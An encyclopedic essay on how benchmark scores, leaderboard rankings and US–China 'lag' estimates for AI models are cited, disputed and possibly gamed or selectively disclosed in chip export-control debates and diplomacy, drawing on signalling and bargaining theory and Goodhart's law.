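# Gaming and strategic disclosure of AI capability indicators in international politics

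## What AI capability indicators are and how they enter diplomacy

An AI capability indicator is a public number or ranking that people treat as a measure of how capable a country's or company's AI systems are. Examples include test scores, leaderboard rankings and estimates of how many months China trails the United States. Engineers and researchers created most of them to compare products, but officials now also cite them when arguing about which chips to sell abroad, how strictly to regulate companies at home and how to deal with a rival government.

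Most of that argument concerns the United States and China. US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have generally had the most capable models at any given date, known as frontier models, and they sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have trailed them, though the size of the gap is disputed. They publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Because decisions now depend on how large the gap looks, governments and companies in both countries have reasons to influence the numbers used to measure it.

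### The main kinds of indicator

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI models, usually by the percentage solved. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, is a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers run many benchmarks themselves and publish the results when they release a model.

Preference leaderboards rank AI models by users' votes. On Arena, the best known, a user sees two answers to the same request without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported a typical result, that developers preferred Moonshot's Kimi K3 to every leading US model in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website).

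Composite indices combine many results into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, publishes a US–China gap in percent. It put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index is often cited alongside these indices, but it is a yearly report that collects other people's data. Its much-quoted gap comes from Arena's ratings, according to Tao's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The AI Index figure is therefore not an independent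 check on Arena.

Governments also test models. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models and to assess the state of international AI competition, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and sometimes joins CAISI's tests.

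The most widely repeated figure is the lag, the number of months between one country reaching a capability level and another reaching the same level. To measure it, an evaluator scores both countries' models on one scale and finds when the leader passed the level the follower has just reached. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, and so reported a lag of about eight months. Many lag figures are based only on someone's judgement, not on a calculation like this.

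### How far the estimates disagree

In 2026 these methods gave very different answers to what looks like one question. After Kimi K3 came out in July, analysts published their own estimates. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported one by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Nathan Lambert gave his in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, and Chris McGuire gave his in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In autumn, the software organisation Mozilla released a study, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the state-owned China Daily published new figures in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The most recent estimate, from 27 November, comes from Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's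 AI ambitions are under threat*.

| Date (2026) | Who estimated, and on what | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index, Arena ratings | 2.7 percent | Tao |
| May | CAISI, benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent | ChinaTechNews |
| July | Fedasiuk, after Kimi K3 | "a matter of weeks" | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce |
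| July | Lambert, after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months | Interconnects |
| July | McGuire, cyber capabilities only | about 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| September | Mozilla, open-weight Chinese models | 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | about 3 percent | China Daily |
| October | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | 2 to 3 months | China Daily |
| November | Tom's Hardware, a possible future lag | up to 9 months | Ahmed |

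Some of the disagreement comes from the units. A percentage of an Arena rating has almost no meaning because, as with chess ratings, the zero point is arbitrary and only differences count. If the leading model has 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and the chess formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), implies that users prefer the leader in about 56 percent of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without any change in users' preferences.

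A gap measured in months, by contrast, is easy to grasp, but the difference in ability it represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 put the doubling time of AI "time horizons" in software engineering at roughly four months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can usually finish. At that pace, a model eight months behind is two doublings behind and manages tasks a quarter as long. So "2.7 percent" and "eight months" could both be accurate in the same spring, but a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different idea of the race from a reader who saw only the other.

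The estimates also cover different models and different skills. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for a DeepSeek model that Kimi K3 later overtook, and McGuire's six-month estimate covers only hacking ability. Ahmed's nine-month figure is a warning about where export controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese laboratories, not a measurement of where they are now.

### Gaming, strategic disclosure and honest error

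When two numbers for one model differ, there are several possible reasons, and the numbers alone do not reveal which one applies.

Gaming means changing an indicator without a matching change in the ability behind it. For example, a developer games a public benchmark by training a model on its questions. Strategic disclosure means choosing what true information to release, when and to whom, in order to influence other people's decisions. Indicators can also be inaccurate through honest error, because of small samples, different test settings, or benchmark questions accidentally included in training data from the web.

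DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how hard these cases are to classify. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the best US systems, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, and reproduced the result, so at least that score was genuine. Much of the difference between the two estimates arose because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. That is consistent with strategic disclosure, but equally with ordinary advertising, since every company likes to show its product at its best and nothing public indicates that DeepSeek had governments in mind. Calling a choice of results strategic in the diplomatic sense requires evidence of its purpose, which is rare.

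### From a score to a decision

A test result usually goes through several people before it affects policy. A journalist or press office summarizes it in a headline or press release, an official quotes that summary, and a decision may follow.

The first three steps took a single day in September 2025. CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. The best US model won on almost all of them, with the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20 percent more. NIST's announcement said that DeepSeek's models "lag behind". In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His statement left out the benchmarks on which the margin was smaller.

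The last step is much harder to document. Officials seldom explain how much a number influenced their decision, and they often give several reasons at once. In October 2026, for example, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. The notice that Tao cites listed supply-chain and data-security risks as grounds and did not mention the models' capabilities.

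### The chip licences of 2025

Export controls require companies to get a government licence to sell certain goods to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips from China. The Biden administration tried to make the US lead as wide as possible and played down the old objection of "foreign availability", which holds that a ban is pointless if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described how the Trump administration revived that objection, arguing that a fixed limit would let the chipmaker Huawei take over the Chinese market as soon as it could match the permitted chips, and that the limit should therefore rise as Chinese chips improve. Under such a rule, an estimate of Huawei's ability largely determines what the United States will sell.

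The H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, was the first test. The administration banned it in the spring of 2025 and lifted the ban in July. Lutnick said on television that the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called it a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). A week later Lutnick said the H20 was comparable to Huawei's best.

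The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, claimed the reverse in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, writing that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could then produce. Both estimates concerned the same two companies in the same month, and each supported the policy its author already favoured.

It is unclear how much the estimate mattered, because Lutnick also gave another reason. He described the H20 as an offer in exchange for looser Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets (Export Compliance Daily, *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm*, 2025). China's commerce ministry disputed this, saying that Washington had lifted the ban on its own initiative (Wang, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*, 2025).

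The capability estimate seems to have had more influence on Trump's decision to clear the stronger H200 on 8 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deliberations who said that Trump saw a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as the NVL72, a system built from Nvidia's most advanced chips.

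That comparison depends heavily on whether it counts systems or chips. The CloudMatrix links 384 Huawei chips and the NVL72 links 72 of Nvidia's, so if the two systems performed equally, each Huawei chip would deliver less than a fifth of an Nvidia chip's performance. The production estimates also varied widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, officials concluded that Huawei could make a few million of the relevant chips in 2026, while other outlets reported that the company was preparing to make 600,000. Aides also said that the policy would preserve a lead of roughly 18 months for US buyers, a figure that Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* repeated without a calculation.

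The public learned all of this from unnamed sources. On the record, the White House referred to the dominance of American technology and to national security. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) raised the reported Huawei assessments with Lutnick in a letter of 12 December. By then Sacks was saying that China had seen through the plan and was "rejecting our chips", as Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported. The refusal does not show whose estimate was right, because a government might turn the H200 away either if it had good chips of its own or if it wanted to protect a weaker industry from competition.

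### July 2026: the comfortable estimate gives way

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes how the gap that people in Washington perceived between US and Chinese AI models shrank from three years or more in late 2022, by some experts' estimates, to months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Sacks put it at three to six months that year. By the spring of 2026 the usual estimate had risen again, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that US policymakers and AI leaders "took comfort" in estimates of six to 12 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months fell within that range.

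Kimi K3 upset this within a day of its release on 16 July. The Next Web's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose"* reported that it topped Arena's front-end coding ranking and came third on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 17 July Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, cited the Arena result and called it "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he used it to argue against bans on new data centres and against proposals that federal agencies approve models before release. The ranking gave him new evidence for the light regulation he had championed for years.

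Others in the administration drew a different lesson. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan 2026, *White House*). If the accusations are true, Kimi K3's score reflects American technology as well as Chinese skill, and a short lag becomes an argument for tighter controls. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer 2026) separates homegrown capability from capability derived from the United States, and argues that policymakers need to know what the gap would be if US companies slowed down.

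The government test appeared on 23 July, a week after the headlines. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best US models in hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5. The overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. McGuire interpreted the assessment as showing a lag of about six months.

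One of the best-known six-to-12-month estimates of the gap came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May, and it concerned only the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set it beside Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of astonishing Chinese speed. But front-end coding votes do not measure those capabilities. The joint cyber assessment does, at least roughly, and McGuire's estimate of six months falls at the edge of Amodei's range. The gap had plainly narrowed in some kinds of work, but there was little evidence that it had collapsed in the cyber capabilities Amodei described.

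The ranking's visible effect on policy was in the arguments people made. US officials floated sanctions over the alleged theft. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna used a gap of "potentially only 3-6 months" to press for more testing of how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026). These examples do not show that a leaderboard position decided anything by itself.

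### The 2026 summits

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing on 14 May and in Washington on 24 September. The US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation before each meeting, first in April and again in September, when it named six of them. China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "baseless". The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed the issues surrounding the September meeting: distillation, chip exports, regulation, and the danger that one side would mistake an AI accident for an attack. Security experts from both countries wanted a hotline and red lines around nuclear systems. The newspaper gave the lag estimates as background to these disputes.

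A week after the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six US technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Contact continued at a lower level, and China's commerce ministry said that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations. This meant that the officials who negotiate over tariffs and exports were also discussing AI.

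AI had a smaller place at the third meeting, set for 19 November in Shenzhen, with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also attending. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine, and that US officials expected the talks with Xi to centre on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. In a speech to business leaders the day before the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI across Asia and the Pacific.

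## When a state gains from looking stronger or weaker

In the H20 dispute, Lutnick and a House committee each preferred the estimate of Huawei that suited their policy. Political scientists have studied this kind of preference since the Cold War, mostly about armies and weapons. Their work helps explain why a government might want its AI industry to look more or less capable than it is.

### Signals and indices

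In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how states influence what other states conclude about them, whether or not those conclusions are accurate. He combined Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people manage the impression they make in everyday life.

Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture that anyone can make easily, such as a minister's claim that his country's AI has caught up. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes an index as evidence that observers trust because it seems too difficult to fake or seems inherent to the actor.

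Observers' trust in evidence of a state's AI capability depends on their belief that nobody is tampering with it. A government that learns which evidence its rival relies on can manipulate that evidence directly. This can be more effective than making claims, because observers already discount claims but still trust the evidence.

*Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) retells a naval example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked invincible and the American ones unimpressive, although the American technology was far superior. A navy that knew foreign observers were counting the launchers on its decks could gain influence by adding more, whether or not they worked.

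Benchmark scores were at first close to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to manipulate, because a high score usually required a good model. A developer who knows that foreign officials read the scores has an extra reason to raise them without improving the model, or to keep them low. Officials who want a reliable index therefore need evidence that the developer did not expect them to use or cannot easily change.

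### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why two governments often cannot exchange accurate figures, even when both would make better decisions with them. Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys value, so some peaceful division of what two states are disputing should leave both better off than fighting.

Suppose the dispute is over $100 and war would cost each side $20. If each side is certain it would win, each expects 100 − 20 = $80 from fighting and rejects any smaller offer. No division of $100 gives both sides $80. More generally, if the two sides estimate their own chances of winning at p and r, an acceptable division exists only if (100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, or p + r ≤ 1.4. Accurate estimates would sum to 1, so the sides can both be somewhat overconfident and still have a division they would accept.

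Rival states could remove their overconfidence by sharing what they know about their own strength, but Fearon pointed out that each also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to mislead the other. A state can exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It can also hide its strength if revealing it would make its forces vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

Fearon then added a stage to his model in which one state can announce anything without penalty before the other makes its demand. He proved that the announcement changes nothing, apart from odd cases in which the other state picks its demands at random. If a rival softened its demands after hearing a certain statement, every state would make that statement, whatever its real strength, and the rival would learn nothing from it. Similarly, if Washington relaxed export controls whenever Beijing reported a nine-month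 lag in AI, Beijing would report that lag whether or not it was true.

An announcement becomes informative when a state must spend resources or risk political damage to make it. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. The later discussion of open-weight releases covers whether giving away a model's parameters belongs on this list.

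Even statements that require no spending or commitment can sometimes be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager modelled negotiations in which a threat may cause a breach in the whole relationship. A state that cares little about the issue then has a reason not to threaten, so a threat is some evidence that the state cares. A Chinese official who boasted of imminent AI supremacy would run a similar risk, since the boast might also damage talks on tariffs and minerals.

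Fearon's argument requires private information, which many disputes about the AI gap do not involve. He treated disagreement between analysts who have the same facts as a separate matter, caused by their limited ability to reason about a complicated world. Much of the difference between "2.7 percent" and "eight months" arises this way, because anyone could test the released models and the evaluators chose different tests. Misrepresentation is a better explanation when only one side can see the facts, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the strength of an unreleased model.

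### When feigning weakness pays

In most theories of crisis bargaining, strong states should show their strength. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asked why China hid its strength in Korea in 1950. China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking North Korea, and a visible army might have deterred them. Instead it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops across the border, with orders to stand still whenever aircraft passed over. Believing that its 440,000 troops faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", the American command launched an offensive on 24 November, which a Chinese counterattack defeated.

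Slantchev argues that a show of strength may persuade the opponent to give way, but if it fails, the opponent enters the fight better prepared. China's troops were highly vulnerable to air attack, so if China had revealed them and failed to prevent the war, it could have lost the war as a result.

In his model, one state knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. The other state can accept the demand, or reject it and fight, with or without buying extra arms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that arming costs 0.2 on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. Arming reduces a strong opponent's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3, which is more than the cost. It reduces a weak opponent's chance only from 0.4 to 0.3, a gain of 0.1, which is less than the cost. If q is the probability that the opponent is strong, the expected gain from arming is 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), which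 exceeds the cost when q is above one half.

A strong state therefore benefits from keeping q below that threshold. Slantchev found that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one. It accepts worse terms in negotiations in return for facing an unprepared opponent or a smaller risk of war.

He also found, surprisingly, that such feints become rarer as the benefit of a successful one grows. This is because an opponent that would suffer badly if caught unprepared will arm as a precaution, even if it thinks the other side is probably weak.

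Slantchev argued that the mechanism works in any setting where a threat may provoke a response that makes the threat less effective. Export controls fit this description fairly well. If the Chinese government advertised its progress to show that the controls were useless, Washington might respond by closing the remaining gaps in them, which would slow that progress. China could gain by looking mediocre if Washington's decision depended on how strong it thought China was, but not if Washington intended to tighten the controls anyway.

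A poor showing, or none at all, is therefore little evidence that a state is weak, which also matters for models that companies never release. Slantchev also argued that open political systems may do worse in a crisis, because public debate reveals how determined their leaders are. He was writing about the will to fight, but a country whose companies announce each advance to customers within weeks may have a similar disadvantage, since its government would find it hard to hide those advances.

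### What to show and what to hide

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied capabilities that work only while they remain secret. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw fails once the enemy repairs the flaw. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but after a spy ring told the Soviets, it lost part of that ability for years. However, a state that keeps a capability secret cannot use it to deter enemies.

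Green and Long (2017) proposed in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a state deciding whether to reveal or hide a capability should consider how unique it is and how easily a rival could counter it. The state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that the rival could easily counter. East German intelligence sources described one such case, CANOPY WING, an American programme for disrupting Soviet military communications, which the Soviets could have blocked fairly easily.

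A government can reveal a capability that it could replace and that its rival would be slow to counter. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

The later *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019) extended the argument to long peacetime rivalries, in which the political gains from a reputation for strength build up over the years. Holmes agreed that such a contest is largely about opinion at home and abroad, since people tend to side with likely winners. He added that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology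 worked while feeding them false details.

AI developers do much the same when they publish a model's scores but keep its training methods secret. By Green and Long's reasoning, a government has little to lose from publicizing general coding skill, because other countries' models also have it and rivals can't easily neutralize it. The government would lose more by revealing a list of software flaws that a model has found in a rival's networks, because the rival could repair them within days. China would also have a strong reason to conceal an unusual source of advanced chips, since the United States could cut off the supply.

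A state can also use disclosure to make a rival spend money. Thomas Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how states reveal part of a capability so that competitors, unsure of the rest, spend heavily on defences. Exaggerating AI capabilities might work the same way, though it could provoke more competition than the state wanted.

### One number, several audiences

Jervis, Fearon and Slantchev mostly consider how one rival reads another. A public AI ranking reaches many readers at once, and they do not all react the same way.

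Allies and foreign buyers usually favor the state that looks stronger in AI. Southeast Asia has become a focus of US and Chinese efforts to build AI partnerships, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), and a government there has little reason to tie itself to the weaker supplier. Buyers also care about price, so a model that is nearly as good may be enough for them. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, quoted a JPMorgan analysis which found that recent Chinese open-weight models came close to the US frontier and were much cheaper to run. Buyers can also try a model before adopting it, which limits how far a seller can exaggerate.

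US technology shares, especially Nvidia's, fell sharply in January 2025 as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1. In *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks*, published in his newsletter Sinocism, Bishop (2025) called the reaction overblown and said that DeepSeek had spent far more than the roughly $6 million some people were citing. A government that wants private investors to fund its data centres has reason to welcome good news about its own companies, and it may not mind if investors lose faith in a rival's.

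A rival government deciding on export controls is the hardest audience to predict. Bishop reported that industry figures saw DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls had failed, while people with a national security background told him the controls had been too loose. DeepSeek's success thus supported arguments for both repealing and expanding the controls.

In a negotiation, a state that looks able to manage alone can ask for more in return for any concession. The London trade talks of June 2025 showed the disadvantage of looking dependent. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese premier urges faster tech applications amid US export controls* reported that US officials offered to remove their latest restrictions if China allowed more rare earth exports to America. The White House economist Kevin Hassett expected both steps to follow immediately after a handshake. The newspaper added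 that the episode had exposed how much China still relied on American technology in several strategic fields. That apparent reliance allowed Washington to demand more in return for access to the technology.

Looking strong creates another problem if the other side expects AI to change the balance of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls this the power shift problem. A country's good conduct today may reveal little about how it would behave once AI had freed it from most outside pressure, and a financial penalty that seems large now might be trivial after rapid economic growth. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's ideas to superintelligent AI and argues that a state might even attack before its rival becomes that powerful. On this view, a government that exaggerates its progress could provoke the confrontation it hoped to deter.

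A government can benefit at home from looking either stronger or weaker. It can use a narrow lead to argue against regulation and for public spending, or cite a wide lead as evidence that its policy works.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how two of these audiences give a state opposing incentives. Suppose the state can appear either three or nine months behind the leader. The leading country has a 50 percent chance of tightening its controls if the state appears three months behind, and a 20 percent chance if it appears nine months behind. Tighter controls would do the state 100 units of harm, by its own valuation.

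The expected cost is 0.5 × 100 = 50 if the state looks close and 0.2 × 100 = 20 if it looks far behind. Looking close therefore costs an extra 30, and the state prefers it only if the added prestige and sales are worth more than 30. In general, looking close pays when

B > (p₃ − p₉) × C,

where B is the value of prestige and sales, p₃ and p₉ are the probabilities of tighter controls at each apparent lag, and C is the cost of those controls.

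Now suppose the leading country regards a strong rival as proof that controls have failed, and loosens them. The two probabilities swap. Looking close now saves 30, so the state would choose to look close even if prestige and sales were worth nothing.

| How the leading country reads strength | Chance of tighter controls if the state looks 3 months behind | Chance if it looks 9 months behind | Cost of looking close |
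|---|---|---|---|
| As a threat | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Equally likely either way | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| As proof that controls failed | 20% | 50% | −30 |

A state rarely knows which reading will prevail. If it puts the chance of the "controls failed" reading at one quarter, the probabilities become 42.5 and 27.5 percent, and the disadvantage of looking close falls from 30 percentage points to 15. A modest change in Beijing's beliefs about arguments in Washington could therefore reverse its choice, even if its AI had not changed.

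The assumed loss of 100 from export controls may also be too high. China turned away the H200 after Trump had cleared it for sale, and a government that wants to protect its own chipmakers may not suffer much from controls. If it loses only 40 from them, the loss from looking close falls from 30 to 12.

Recent US decisions do not all fit one row of the table. After R1 appeared, Bishop wrote that he would not be surprised if the administration responded by banning the H20. The ban came that spring, though the sequence alone does not prove that DeepSeek was the cause. Kimi K3's success in 2026 led officials to talk of sanctions over alleged copying. Strong Chinese models brought calls for tighter restrictions, but Trump reportedly cleared the H200 for export because he believed that Huawei already offered comparable systems.

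One plausible explanation for the difference is that American officials see a strong Chinese chip as a sign that withholding American chips is pointless, but a strong Chinese model as a sign that China is making good use of the American chips and models it can get. If so, a Chinese government that wanted American chips would do best to look strong in chipmaking and weak in models. However, a handful of decisions, each with several possible motives, cannot establish the pattern.

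### What officials and company leaders have said

The clearest admission of weakness came in a private meeting on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Premier Li Qiang that Chinese companies were working to catch up but that US restrictions on advanced chips were still a bottleneck. Bishop quoted the remark from the Wall Street Journal, which attributed it to people familiar with the meeting.

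Liang's private remark to Premier Li is better evidence than a speech written for foreigners, because Li had other sources and no American official was present to mislead. Liang may have had a motive to stress the shortage, since a company that lacks chips may hope for government help in getting them. But Bishop also noted that DeepSeek's leaders had described chips as a bottleneck on several other occasions, so they do not seem to have tailored the message to one listener, and the simplest explanation is that it was true.

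Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave China's leadership a different picture. At a meeting with business leaders, he reassured Xi Jinping that the country's problems with chips and operating systems were coming under control, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei is brushing off US-imposed chip sanctions, or so it claims*. Both men could have been honest, because China can make progress in producing chips and still not have enough of them. Their interests also differed, since DeepSeek needs chips and Huawei sells them. Anyone who quoted only one of them as the Chinese view would misjudge how much the controls hurt.

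Chinese state media have generally chosen the flattering figures. The Global Times article that Sputnik reprinted, published on the day of the Washington summit in September 2026, cited the 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index to argue that Americans were right to feel anxious. Its experts described both US calls to slow AI development and US refusals to do so as ways of containing China. A government that mainly feared tighter controls would have little reason to spread the 2.7 percent figure. China may value the prestige more, or hope to persuade Americans that containment has failed. Global Times may also have written the article mainly for Chinese readers. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson it quoted, Guo Jiakun, did not estimate the gap and said only that fear-mongering and vicious competition served nobody's interests.

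US officials have portrayed their country's lead over China in AI both as large and as at risk. In September 2025 Lutnick told an audience choosing between American and Chinese products that DeepSeek was trailing far behind, and warned against relying on foreign AI. A year later House Speaker Mike Johnson, arguing about domestic rules, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the need to stay ahead.

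This is what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence of manipulation. The gap did narrow in some kinds of work between the two statements, and a large lead can still be lost. Stronger evidence would be one official giving two audiences incompatible estimates in the same month. Lutnick came close by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and also a match for Huawei's best, but both descriptions could be true if Huawei was far enough behind.

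### Whether governments control the numbers

This analysis treats the state as a single actor that decides how strong to look, but private laboratories build the models and publish most of the results, for their own reasons, which a later section examines. If governments do not direct these laboratories, a high score may have no diplomatic purpose.

DeepSeek's early history supports the objection. Before the January 2025 meeting, it had attracted little attention from China's top policymakers, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. Liang had given only two media interviews in the previous two years, as Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reported. A company the state had picked to display its strength would probably have had a higher profile. American companies openly contradict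 their government. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and within days Johnson rejected any moratorium.

Governments, however, publish some indicators themselves, as CAISI does with its tests of Chinese models, and state-owned newspapers in China decide which estimates to print. A government that has no say in what a laboratory releases can still choose which of a dozen published figures to repeat. Because estimates ranged from weeks to eight months in a single year, that choice gives it considerable latitude in how strong or weak it makes a country look. The theory is therefore more plausible as an explanation of official statements than of the release of a particular model.

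The objection also becomes weaker as companies grow more prominent. At the meeting with Li, Liang sat among officials, academics and heads of state-owned conglomerates and gave his opinion on government policy. Such an invitation gives DeepSeek a reason to consider how its results will look to the government, even if it doesn't give the government control over what the company publishes. Foreign observers may assume that a company and its government are coordinating whether or not they are. The experts in the Global Times treated Amodei's appeal and Johnson's refusal as parts of one American strategy, although the two men disagreed publicly.

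## Why a measure loses information once decisions depend on it

Developers who know that officials read their scores have a reason to raise those scores without improving their models. Economists and social scientists noticed the same problem in other statistics in the 1970s. Later work explains how and when the problem arises.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to target whichever measure of money had so far tracked national income most closely. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that by 1975 many of these links between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that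 "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line, based on limited evidence. The usual version is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is narrower, because it concerns the relationship between two quantities. Central banks could still count money accurately after 1975, but they could no longer infer much about incomes from the count. Similarly, a benchmark score can correctly count solved problems and still be a poor guide to a country's AI capability.

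Goodhart also observed that authorities like to show they have met their targets, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them claim success. A government that cites a wide AI lead as proof that its export controls work has little reason to question how that lead was measured.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social programmes in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). The more people use a number to make social decisions, he argued, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on how much the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which is much like a developer training a model on benchmark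 questions.

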